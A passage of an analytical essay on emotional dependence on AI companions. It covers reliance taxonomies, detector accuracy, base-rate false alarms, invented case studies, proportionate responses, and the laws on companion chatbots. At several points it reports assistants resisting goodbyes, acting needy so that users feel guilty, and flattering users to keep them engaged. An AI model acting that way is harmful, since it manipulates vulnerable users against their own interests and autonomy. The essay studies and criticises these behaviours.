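The fifth prediction is that leaving becomes harder even as enjoyment falls, and the evidence from loss supports only half of this. It confirms that losing an assistant can be very painful for some people, as the sadness at parting in the UK trial already suggested. But the most visible mourners seem to have loved their companions until the end. Many of GPT-4o's defenders campaigned because they still preferred it to its successors, which counts against the prediction.

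The best evidence for the prediction would come from people who had stopped enjoying the assistant but kept returning to it. They might be distressed when it closed and relieved a few weeks later. A study of forum posts would probably miss them, since people who are glad to be free of a chatbot have little reason to join a campaign to bring it back.

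## Reading the markers in one relationship

Finding people who would be relieved to be rid of an assistant means looking closely at individual relationships, and different observers see different parts of a relationship. The company that runs Ruth's assistant can read everything she types to it, but it can't tell whether she still rings her friend at ten o'clock. The friend knows the calls have stopped but hasn't read the chats.

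### Reliance and harm in 114 conversations

Nguyen and colleagues tried to identify the signs from conversations alone. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 ways a user may rely on an AI and, separately, 35 harms, such as distress, loss of autonomy and isolation. A harm counts only if something in the conversation links it to the AI. If a man tells his chatbot that his divorce has made him miserable, his misery does not count.

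The researchers applied both lists to chats donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. After they removed pure role-play, 114 conversations from 110 people remained. Three to five researchers labelled each conversation and kept only the labels that a majority agreed on. The table shows how often each form of reliance appeared and how well the best automatic detector found it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means it found no cases.

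| What the user does | Conversations (of 114) | Times labelled | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a friend, a partner or a being with feelings | 58 | 457 | 0.70 |
| Shares private matters | 35 | 608 | 0.85 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 22 | 201 | 0.91 |
| Relies on it for comfort | 16 | 178 | 0.78 |
| Gives it authority over feelings or decisions | 13 | 87 | 0.93 |
| Changes mood in response to its words | 9 | 32 | 0.91 |
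| Gets upset when it drops its usual role | 8 | 42 | 0.77 |
| Feels hurt after a conflict with it | 6 | 24 | 0.78 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 | 16 | 0.96 |
| Feels less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says it fills a gap in human company | 4 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Makes it part of their own identity | 3 | 26 | 0.91 |
| Fears or grieves its loss or alteration | 2 | 27 | 0.96 |
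| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because reliance includes telling an AI that your parents have been fighting or asking it whether you should end a relationship. Both versions of Ruth would count. The results also support Nguyen and colleagues' view that reliance is not harmful in itself, since at least 60 of the 72 conversations with signs of it contained no harm that the researchers could see.

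The signs were also concentrated in a few relationships. Five conversations contained 60.7% of the messages that showed reliance, so the message counts mostly describe five people. All 27 expressions of fear or grief about losing the AI came from two people.

The harms varied greatly in seriousness. One man told his Replika that he had just discovered his wife of 20 years had cheated on him. It asked for his name, and he replied that he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. Replika's question hurt him, but nothing here suggests that he couldn't leave. Another user, who said it made her sad to be talking to an AI, came closer to capture because she seemed to have nobody else.

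The two lists partly overlap, because the harms include "dependency" and "attachment." Dependency was the harm that most often accompanied reliance on the AI for comfort, partly because the two are defined similarly.

### What the detectors missed

Nguyen and colleagues tested three language models as detectors, with several kinds of instructions. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions met their standard. The reported scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations using the same messages they used to measure its performance.

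No detector found any cases of the other two behaviours, feeling less need to talk to other people and returning despite attempts to stop. Of the 14 behaviours, these are the closest to capture, because one concerns the loss of alternatives and the other the difficulty of leaving. But the researchers had only five examples of the first and one of the second. A detector that finds 45% of such remarks on average would still miss all five about one time in 20. The result is therefore evidence that the detectors aren't very good at finding these remarks, though they could still be mediocre.

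More examples might not solve the problem, because people may seldom tell an assistant such things. Many of the chat histories were also too short to contain them. Half of the 63 with usable dates covered no more than a few hours, which leaves little time to give up an assistant, relapse and mention it. The researchers also confirmed no cases of isolation, but a transcript would reveal isolation only if the user mentioned it.

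Nguyen and colleagues suggest looking for compulsive use in usage patterns and users' own reports. If someone deletes an app every Sunday and reinstalls it every Tuesday, the dates are more informative than anything in the chats. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk may be subtle and spread across many messages. Its work on recognising such signs has so far covered self-harm and harm to others.

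### What questionnaires measure

Asking users the right questions can reveal what a transcript leaves out. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire from interviews with 52 people who had emotional relationships with AI, and tested it on 673 Chinese users. Its 20 items cover how real the AI's care feels, anxiety about separation, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

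Chen and colleagues deliberately left open whether such bonds are good or bad, so a high score indicates only a strong bond. Someone in a happy, harmless relationship could score as high as someone who longs to escape theirs. Anxiety about separation doesn't show whether a bond is good or bad either, for the same reason that grief over a lost companion doesn't. Of the 52 interviewees, 33 described negative reactions to the AI becoming unavailable or losing its memory.

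Other questionnaires measure dependence, which may occur alongside a good relationship. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. A researcher who took satisfaction as proof that a relationship was healthy would miss some of these users.

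Users also have their own idea of what dependence means. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent, yet their scores on existing scales did not indicate dependence. They described dependence as a combination of constant use, a wish to save effort and a habit of delegating tasks, and they worried about losing abilities and confidence. Managing feelings was a minor motive, with a median of 2 out of 5, compared with 1 among the others.

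The existing scales may omit something important, or these young adults may mean something different by "dependent". Either way, "Are you dependent on AI?" is a poor question for identifying capture. A student who can no longer write an email without ChatGPT may say yes, while someone who has stopped seeing friends may say no. It would be better to ask what the person has stopped doing and what happened when they last tried to go without the assistant.

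Researchers have a similar problem with terms. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use and finds that researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One study that claimed to examine reliance was about emotional bonding. Two studies could therefore report the same rate of "dependence" when one had counted people who delegate their coursework and the other had counted people who can't sleep without saying goodnight to an AI companion. Most of the 37 studies surveyed people only once, and more than half used students.

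Some scales include items about losing control. PsyPost describes one with items about trying and failing to cut back. Failed attempts are closer to capture than affection or time spent are, but a person who has never tried to cut back can't report failing.

### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether people become attached or addicted to AI in the strict psychological sense. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues, whose review of 12 studies Dolan reports, judged attachment by the same four signs that De Freitas lists. They defined problematic use as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm.

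The reviewers' negative verdict on attachment and addiction is a judgement about the existing evidence, so it can't show that nobody is addicted. The evidence was also limited. The original search records had not survived, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the set of studies, and they don't claim it is complete. The set combined research on physical robots and chatbots, some of it from before modern language models.

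Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, take the opposite view. They distinguish addiction to escapist role-play, to artificial companions and to endless rounds of questions and answers. According to Neuroscience News, they compared hundreds of users' experiences with six standard components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with work or relationships and relapse after attempts to quit. Such accounts can show that some people experience their use this way, but not how many do or what a clinician would find.

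Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations, so it is more a reason to study the idea than evidence that it is correct.

This dispute matters less than one might expect when judging a particular relationship, because people can suffer harm without meeting the criteria for any disorder. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) makes this point about Replika users' grief and anger when the company removed erotic role-play, describing a pattern similar to addiction "even if not clinically diagnosable". A man who spends his evenings with a chatbot for a year might lose his closest friends, and that loss would harm him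 even if a psychiatrist found no disorder.

The two sides also largely agree on what to look for. Impram and colleagues' criteria for problematic use include loss of control and continuing despite harm, and Shen and colleagues look for relapse and conflict. They disagree about whether the existing studies justify calling these signs an addiction. That question matters for treatment and research, but a relative who notices the signs can respond before it is settled.

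### How much each sign is worth

A marker is useful if captured users show it more often than other users. Suppose that 80% of captured users and 40% of others talk to an assistant for more than an hour a day. Learning that someone does this doubles the odds that they are captured. Now suppose that 40% of captured users and 2% of others have tried and failed to stop. Learning of a failed attempt multiplies the odds by 20, even though most captured users have never made one. Learning that someone has not made one is only mildly reassuring, because it reduces the odds by less than half.

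These percentages are made up. Researchers can't calculate real ones because they have no sample of users known to be captured. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is looking for early warning signs of unhealthy attachment. It has started with court documents, because chats are usually private, and is also exploring simulated users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). Like the chat logs of delusional spirals, court cases leave out users who came to no harm.

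All the grades below are therefore inferences, based on how closely each sign fits the definition of capture and on what trials and surveys have found.

| Sign | Grade | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | Weak alone | Heavy users show more signs of dependence, but they chose their hours |
| A warm assistant | Weak alone | Trials found more attachment, but no average harm to emotional health over four weeks |
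| Confiding in it | Weak alone | Common among users, and unhappy people have more to confide |
| Affection for it | Weak alone | Common among users, and people also love what is good for them |
| Shrinking outside ties | Stronger | Part of the definition; one trial found that AI use replaces some human contact |
| Wanting it more while liking it less | Stronger | Close to the definition; a trial found slightly more of it with a courting assistant |
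| Handing over judgement | Stronger | Users' accounts and chats only |
| Failed attempts to stop | Stronger | Close to the definition; users' accounts only |
| Distress that disrupts life | Stronger | Users' accounts and posts only |
| An assistant that resists goodbyes | Stronger, as a sign of pressure | An experiment found that it briefly delays leaving; any lasting effect is a guess |
| Taking its advice back to other people | Sign of support | Individual cases and the definition |
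| Tolerating disagreement | Sign of support | Inferred from research on flattery |

The weak signs can still prompt a closer look. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) points out that people who use conversational AI the same amount may do so for casual enjoyment, for some extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

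A person's other relationships are a useful marker mainly when they change, for instance when the person starts turning down invitations in order to talk to the assistant, or stops calling old friends because the assistant is easier company.

Asking for advice is different from handing over judgement. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' data had talked to a chatbot about her relationship and told it that she would hold it responsible if a break-up went badly. A useful check is whether the person can give their own reasons for a decision and has ever rejected the assistant's advice.

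A failed attempt to stop using an assistant is the strongest evidence of dependence when the person was trying to stop because the assistant was harming them. Someone who gives up the assistant for a bet and returns after three days because they enjoy it has shown little sign of dependence.

Distress can even lead people to end the relationship. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study of 25 Replika users in which updates and technical faults caused grief and drove people to leave. The presence of distress is less informative than how long it lasts and whether the person loses sleep, work or other relationships because of it.

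An assistant that resists goodbyes puts some pressure on a user to stay, but its behavior doesn't show whether the pressure works on that person. The user's guilt is a better indication. Smith and colleagues describe chatbots that appear needy and reliant on a daily visit, which can make users feel obliged to look after them. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' data told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. If she returned mainly to avoid that guilt, then guilt was part of what made it hard for her to leave.

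Taking an assistant's advice back to other people is a good sign because it helps the user keep other sources of support. Another user in the same data often discussed her family with a chatbot called Lexa. It encouraged her to seek support from people, and she said that doing so had helped. But she also told it that she felt she had nothing left to live for. A sign of support makes capture less likely, but it doesn't mean that the person is safe. Someone who says she has nothing left to live for needs help whatever role the assistant plays.

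In a supportive relationship, the user tolerates disagreement from both the assistant and other people. The assistant sometimes contradicts the user, who doesn't then look for a more agreeable answer. The user can also hear a friend criticise the assistant's advice without dropping the friend. An assistant's reputation is a poor guide to how much it challenges a particular user. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) treats the balance between flattery and appropriate challenge as a property of the interaction. It argues that after 500 conversations, an assistant with memory differs from the one the user first met, partly because of how that user has behaved. A fair test would therefore use the user's recent chats with that assistant.

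### Two users over three months

Leila and Graham are invented. Leila has just moved to Leeds and uses Replika, while Graham is an accountant who uses ChatGPT. The figures come from short notes each of them kept.

| | Leila, month 1 | Leila, month 3 | Graham, month 1 | Graham, month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week with the assistant | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Enjoyment out of 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
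| Friends and relatives seen each week | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Personal messages checked with it before sending, per week | 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Longest break when they meant to take one | None tried | A whole weekend | None tried | One day of a planned week |

Leila calls her companion Sam and says she loves it. She has told it things nobody else knows, and she cried when an update changed its manner in the second month. She would probably score high on Chen and colleagues' questionnaire. When she says goodnight, Sam tends to ask why she is leaving.

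In the fifth week she was nervous about joining a choir, rehearsed with Sam what she would say, and went. When Sam suggested that she had been hard on her brother, she argued, then thought about it and rang him. Her brother thought Sam had misunderstood most of the quarrel. She told Sam that evening and kept talking to both of them. On the weekend of a friend's wedding she left the app closed, missed it a little and slept well.

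Graham calls ChatGPT "the tool" and would laugh at the idea of loving it. He first used it to word an apology to his girlfriend after a row. By the second month he was pasting in her messages and asking what she really meant. By the third he would not answer her until it had approved his draft, and if its reply worried him he opened a new chat and asked again. This often went on until two in the morning, and he was late for work twice. He stopped going to the pub on Thursdays because he spent the evening on his replies. He no longer thinks the conversations help. He tried to stop for a week but lasted a day, and his second attempt ended the same evening.

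The relationship probably supports Leila and has probably captured Graham. Leila shows all the weak signs, but her circle of friends has grown and she can take a break without much trouble. The one stronger sign in her case is that Sam is reluctant to let her go, but she leaves anyway. Graham shows little affection, but he now sees fewer people, enjoys the assistant less, hands decisions over to it and can't keep to a break. An observer couldn't have reached either conclusion in the first month, and might well have worried more about Leila, who saw one person a week, than about Graham, who saw four.

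Graham's signs could have another cause. Depression can reduce enjoyment, disturb sleep, make decisions harder and keep people away from their friends. If he still enjoys football on the Sundays when he plays, depression is less likely but still possible. He may also be very anxious about losing his girlfriend. Before he had ChatGPT, he might have asked his friends for reassurance just as often, until they got tired of it. In that case, the assistant would have removed a limit on how often he could seek reassurance, but it wouldn't have created the anxiety.

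Further evidence could change either judgment. If Graham and his girlfriend made up and he stopped checking his messages without effort, the three months would look more like temporary overreliance than capture. If Leila began to miss choir practice because Sam seemed hurt when she went out, her case would be worth reassessing.

### Why most alarms could be false

The notes on Leila and Graham contain far more than a company would normally know about its users. A company could instead run an automatic detector on everyone's chats, but if the problem is rare, even a good detector can be wrong in most of the cases it flags.

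Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of affected users, and 95% specificity, meaning it leaves 95% of unaffected users unflagged. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 users at two rates of the problem.

| | 10.5% affected | 0.15% affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected users | 10,500 | 150 |
| Affected users flagged | 9,450 | 135 |
| Unaffected users flagged | 4,475 | 4,993 |
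| Share of alarms that are right | 68% | 2.6% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, affected users are so rare that the 5% of unaffected users it flags by mistake outnumber them. To be right about at least half of the users it flags, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 unaffected users.

The higher rate is the share of conversations in Nguyen and colleagues' data that contained some harm. The lower one comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Neither figure measures capture. The higher rate comes from people who chose to donate their chats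 with companions, and it counts harms as mild as irritation. The lower rate covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only want practical help such as a recipe.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also explains that finding a useful share of the rare cases means accepting some false alarms, as when testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

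Nguyen and colleagues' detectors have the same problem on a smaller scale. In their tests, one message in five showed the behaviour a detector was meant to find, and 79% of the alarms from the best detector of private disclosures were correct. In the full set of chats, only about 5% of messages contained such disclosures, so at the same error rates about 44% of its alarms would be correct. That estimate is probably a little low, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult messages in the tests.

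A relative who is worried about Graham is better placed than the company to judge his situation. People usually have a reason to worry about someone, so the chance that something is wrong is already well above 0.15% before anyone counts the markers. The relative may also have evidence that isn't in the chats.

At a rate of 0.15%, a company could raise the share of correct alarms from 2.6% to about 33% by adding a second detector of the same quality, if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But if both detectors reacted to affectionate language, both would flag Leila and miss Graham. The company would learn more by asking Leila and Graham when they last saw a friend.

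## Choosing a response in proportion to the signs

Anyone who wants to help, whether a company or a worried relative, has to consider how likely it is that the user has become dependent on the assistant, and how much damage the response would do if they haven't. Asking Leila when she last saw a friend would do no harm, even though she turns out to be fine, but blocking her AI companion for a month might hurt her.

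Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses need stronger evidence, and that an automatic detector alone should never justify a drastic one. A simple calculation supports them. Let p be the probability that the user is captured, B the good a response does if so, and H the harm it does if not. On average the response does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H).

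With made-up values, a tactful question that would do either 9 units of good or 1 of harm is worth asking once p exceeds 10%. A month-long block that would do either 10 units of good or 15 of harm is worth imposing only once p exceeds 60%.

A single sign seldom raises p that far. Suppose that 1 user in 100 is captured, and that in any week 60% of captured users and 10% of others let the assistant make an important decision for them. Seeing this once raises p from 1% to about 6%, which is too low to justify even asking the question. Seeing it three weeks in a row would raise p to 69% if the weeks were independent. The true figure is lower because they aren't independent. Someone going through a divorce, for example, may lean on an assistant for a month and then stop. A different sign, such as a failed attempt to take a break, would usually add more than a fourth week of the same one. Nguyen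 and colleagues likewise want recurring and combined patterns, rather than isolated signals, to trigger a response.

### Changes that need no diagnosis

A company can make some changes for all users without identifying who has become dependent. The mildest is to make the assistant seek emotional closeness less by default. Users might lose little, since people in the UK trial became more attached to the versions that sought closeness without finding them more helpful. But a caring companion relieved loneliness far better than a formal one, which is a reason to remove claims of need and longing before removing warmth.

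Chen and Hiniker suggest that a companion should match the intimacy the user shows instead of always escalating it, and should stop ending every turn with a question. They base this on interviews and have not tested it. Matching also has a gap, since the companion would declare love back to a user who declared it on the first evening.

There is better evidence for honest disagreement. Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between people with a sycophantic assistant and those with a neutral or challenging one. In a separate experiment with 391 people, though, those who discussed a problem with the neutral assistant felt less supported at the time. They rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations lower, and its recognition of their strengths 0.73 lower, than people with the sycophantic assistant did. They rated its practical information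 about the same.

A less flattering assistant may also leave people with more reason to talk to someone else. Another 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two assistants and then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked the situation through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18). The experiment measured expectations, so it can't show whether people went on to talk to others less.

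Letting users pick a style would not solve the problem, because most people who tried all three versions chose the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that prevention will depend mainly on developers. But developers can overcorrect. An assistant that has heard only Ruth's side has no more reason to defend her sister than to condemn her. It can still say that it has heard only one side and ask what the sister might say.

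Having assistants accept a user's goodbye without trying to prolong the conversation is the easiest change to justify. In a randomised experiment, manipulative replies to goodbyes kept people in conversations longer. One app in the audit of farewells never used such replies, so a company can do without them. Users lose almost nothing, and outsiders can test for the change by sending a few hundred goodbyes. But it helps only people who try to leave, so it wouldn't help Graham, whose assistant never pleads with him to stay.

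### Reminders and questions

Some companies and lawmakers favour regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against relying on these reminders, as the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee reports in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People in relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbots aren't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge or tease them, and confiding deepens attachment. A reminder meant to weaken their attachment could therefore strengthen it.

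Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person could also make someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them feel more alone. The researchers fear that some users might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, as one young person who died suggested in their last message. These concerns rest on arguments and individual cases, and the effects haven't been measured. The researchers expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want studies of how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them. Companies could easily run such a trial by randomly varying the wording and timing of reminders, then asking users about loneliness and attachment some weeks later.

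Telling Graham that two hours have passed seems less risky than telling him that Sam isn't real, because it doesn't belittle the relationship. The wording still matters. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes users who judged themselves for being dependent. Graham has already failed twice to stop, so he would learn nothing new from a message calling his use unhealthy, and it might make him hide his use from the friends who could help.

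Nguyen and colleagues instead propose that when a user repeatedly defers to the assistant, it could ask for the user's own view before giving advice, or offer several possibilities rather than one answer. Graham's assistant might ask what he wants his girlfriend to understand before editing his draft. This would slow the habit without refusing him help, but nobody has shown that it works for emotional reliance. Graham could also avoid the questions by opening a new chat, as he already does when he dislikes a reply.

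### Other people, limits and professional help

An assistant can also encourage contact with other people. The trial in which students texted a stranger suggests that such contact reduces loneliness more than a chatbot does, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's advice gets people to seek contact. The advice is useless, and possibly cruel, to someone whose illness has left them with nobody to ring. Any such advice should at least be specific. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) notes that standardised responses can disrupt the authenticity users want. "Have you told your friend about the visit?" is more likely to help Ruth than a paragraph about support networks.

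In the deactivation trial, people who went without AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, which gives some support for limits on use. But those people had volunteered. One user in the study of teenagers' overreliance reported a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable, and a sudden limit could have the same effect on the people it is meant to protect.

A limit on everyone's use would also restrict many people who would have stopped anyway. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the researchers asked participants four weeks after the trial whether they had continued with their daily task. Only 14 of the 65 who answered in the chatbot group had, compared with 40 of 65 in the group that played word games, and only six of the 14 were still using the chatbot. This suggests that three weeks of daily contact is not enough to make most people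 dependent, but the participants had not sought out a companion themselves, so the result is weak evidence about people who have.

Referral to professional help makes sense when someone is in danger, whether or not they have become dependent on the assistant. It also helps when the signs have several possible causes, since a doctor could find out whether Graham is depressed. Alerting a relative or the police without the user's consent is much more intrusive. It may save a life in an emergency, but a false alarm exposes private conversations and may teach the user to stop mentioning the thoughts that prompted it.

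A relative worried about Graham could start by inviting him to the pub on Thursday. If he kept refusing, the relative could ask what happened when he tried to stop, and offer to keep him company on the first evenings if he tried again. Taking his phone would be a bad first step, because he would lose his way of coping before he had another.

### Withdrawing the assistant

Withdrawal is the most drastic response, and companies often use it for safety reasons. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 disruptions to AI companions, and safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of them.

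In 19 of the 30 cases, the researchers could compare Reddit posts from before and after the change. On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% at the time of the change, and the odds that it expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. When a company removed something users relied on to keep the relationship going, such as access to a particular model, the odds of suicidal expression relative to their earlier level were 46% higher than after milder changes.

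When a company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, the odds that a post expressed loneliness were also 49% higher on the same comparison. This gap then shrank by nearly 4% a day, a rate that would close it in about ten days. Poor communication beforehand made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction, but depressive posts increased more over the following two weeks. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced feelings of loss.

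These estimates are uncertain because there were only 19 cases, many of the ranges for individual effects include zero, and the researchers usually included a change only if users had protested about it. The figures also describe posts rather than people, so they would rise if distressed users simply posted more. A two-week window can't show whether anyone was better off a few months later.

If a company must end a companion, the results support giving notice, letting people keep their conversations and offering some help with the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on designing safer endings, borrows the idea of ambiguous loss, the loss of something neither fully present nor fully gone. A companion that comes back with a different personality fits that description, so a clear ending may be kinder than bringing it back changed.

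Withdrawing a model may not end a user's bond with it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions when GPT-4o was about to be withdrawn in February 2026. These versions have only the safeguards their owners choose to add.

### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. It also revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to make explicit that they should support and respect users' relationships with other people. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped define what unhealthy attachment looks like.

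Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Under it, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and Claude should give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Among companion apps, Character.AI has made the most drastic change. Do and colleagues describe its October 2025 announcement that under-18s would lose access to open-ended conversations by late November. This protects minors but distresses some of them, and it doesn't help dependent adults.

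OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a public framework. Because the rules are published, anyone can send the model test messages and compare its replies with them. Outsiders could also have a simulated user talk to the model for weeks and see whether it starts to discourage other friendships. But they can't see how real users respond, which matters most for dependence. They also can't verify OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, because it depends on the company's own definitions and private conversations.

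Companies have released some of what they know. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophancy most often in advice about relationships. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI promised more tests of emotional impact and said the company would share what it learned, but OpenAI still decides what to release. Nguyen and colleagues want providers to be open about whether and how they detect risky reliance. They also warn that this monitoring could become surveillance, particularly if a company kept a profile of each user's weaknesses and used it to increase engagement. One of these researchers sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being, so the company does take outside advice, but this doesn't amount to an audit.

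### What the law requires

California's SB 243 and New York's companion law, both passed in 2025, mostly concern self-harm, disclosure and, in California, minors. China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, also address dependence.

| What the rule addresses | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | No rule | No rule | Bans inducing it and requires warnings |
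| Leaving a conversation | No rule | No rule | Bans obstructing it |
| Self-harm | Protocol with referral to crisis services | Protocol with referral to crisis services | Intervention, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Break reminders every three hours, limits on sexual material | No separate rule | No virtual partners or relatives, and a mode with time limits |
| Disclosure that it is AI | When a user could be misled | At the start and every three hours | To all users, and again on signs of dependence |
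| End of the service | No rule | No rule | Advance notice where possible |

An early draft of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and attempts to increase engagement, but legislators removed that part. So a companion that begs an adult user not to log off would not break either American law by that alone.

*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the Chinese measures, shows how much further they go. Providers must not please users so much that they induce dependence or addiction and damage real relationships, and must not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. They must end the conversation promptly when a user asks to leave. They must also let users copy their chat histories, one form of practical help that Do and colleagues looked for.

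The rules on reminders are weaker. If a provider notices signs of dependence, it must show a prominent notice that the content comes from AI, a kind of reminder that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo doubt. It must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents this second reminder as a response to signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's full text it applies to all users.

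Enforcement may be difficult, since an official would have to decide when pleasing a user becomes excessive. The fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone has been harmed, though the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. The measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so a general-purpose assistant could be covered or excluded depending on how people use it. Users also lose some privacy, because providers must monitor them for signs of crisis. And the measures serve the state's interests as well as the user's, since the same article that forbids inducing dependence also forbids content contrary to "socialist core values".

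Courts have not settled what companies owe to dependent users either. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued the company behind Character.AI. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise the complaint, she alleges that her son became deeply attached to one of its characters, withdrew from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed without deciding whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has found that the chatbot caused his death.

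### The objection from adult autonomy

Most of these responses interfere with something an adult has chosen. People may marry unwisely, join a demanding church or spend every evening on a hobby, and others generally have no right to stop them. Nguyen and colleagues admit that calling a pattern overreliance can involve unstated assumptions about how people ought to find support. Applying the label wrongly would do the most harm to people with few alternatives, such as the survey respondent whose ill health had left AI as their main source of company.

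Choosing the support may also be part of what makes it work. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports this result in its title, and also finds that such support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. The first finding is a reason to leave willing users alone, though the second suggests that their preference for the assistant may partly be a product of using it. But friends, books and churches change people's preferences too, so this can't be enough to override what an adult wants.

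The objection is strong against forced breaks, secret monitoring and calls to relatives outside an emergency, but much weaker against a rule that an assistant must let people leave. Leila's agreement to talk to Sam didn't include letting Sam make her feel guilty for going to bed. If she can't easily withdraw her consent, she is no longer continuing by consent. Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they use people's impulse to look after a relationship to benefit the product rather than the people themselves.

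Regulators have made this distinction before. Chen and Hiniker describe how the dating company Match Group notified users that someone liked them in order to draw them back or sell them subscriptions. A US Federal Trade Commission order restricted the company's deceptive advertising and made subscriptions easier to cancel, but did not limit how much adults could use dating apps.

Role-play is a harder case because some adults want a jealous lover in a story. A company can allow that and still have the character stop acting jealous when the user says goodnight.

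None of this would justify taking ChatGPT away from Graham. It doesn't get in the way of his leaving, and his difficulty seems to come from habit and fear of losing his girlfriend. But he has twice decided to stop. If he asked a friend to set the password on a blocking program for two weeks, the friend would be helping him carry out his own decision.
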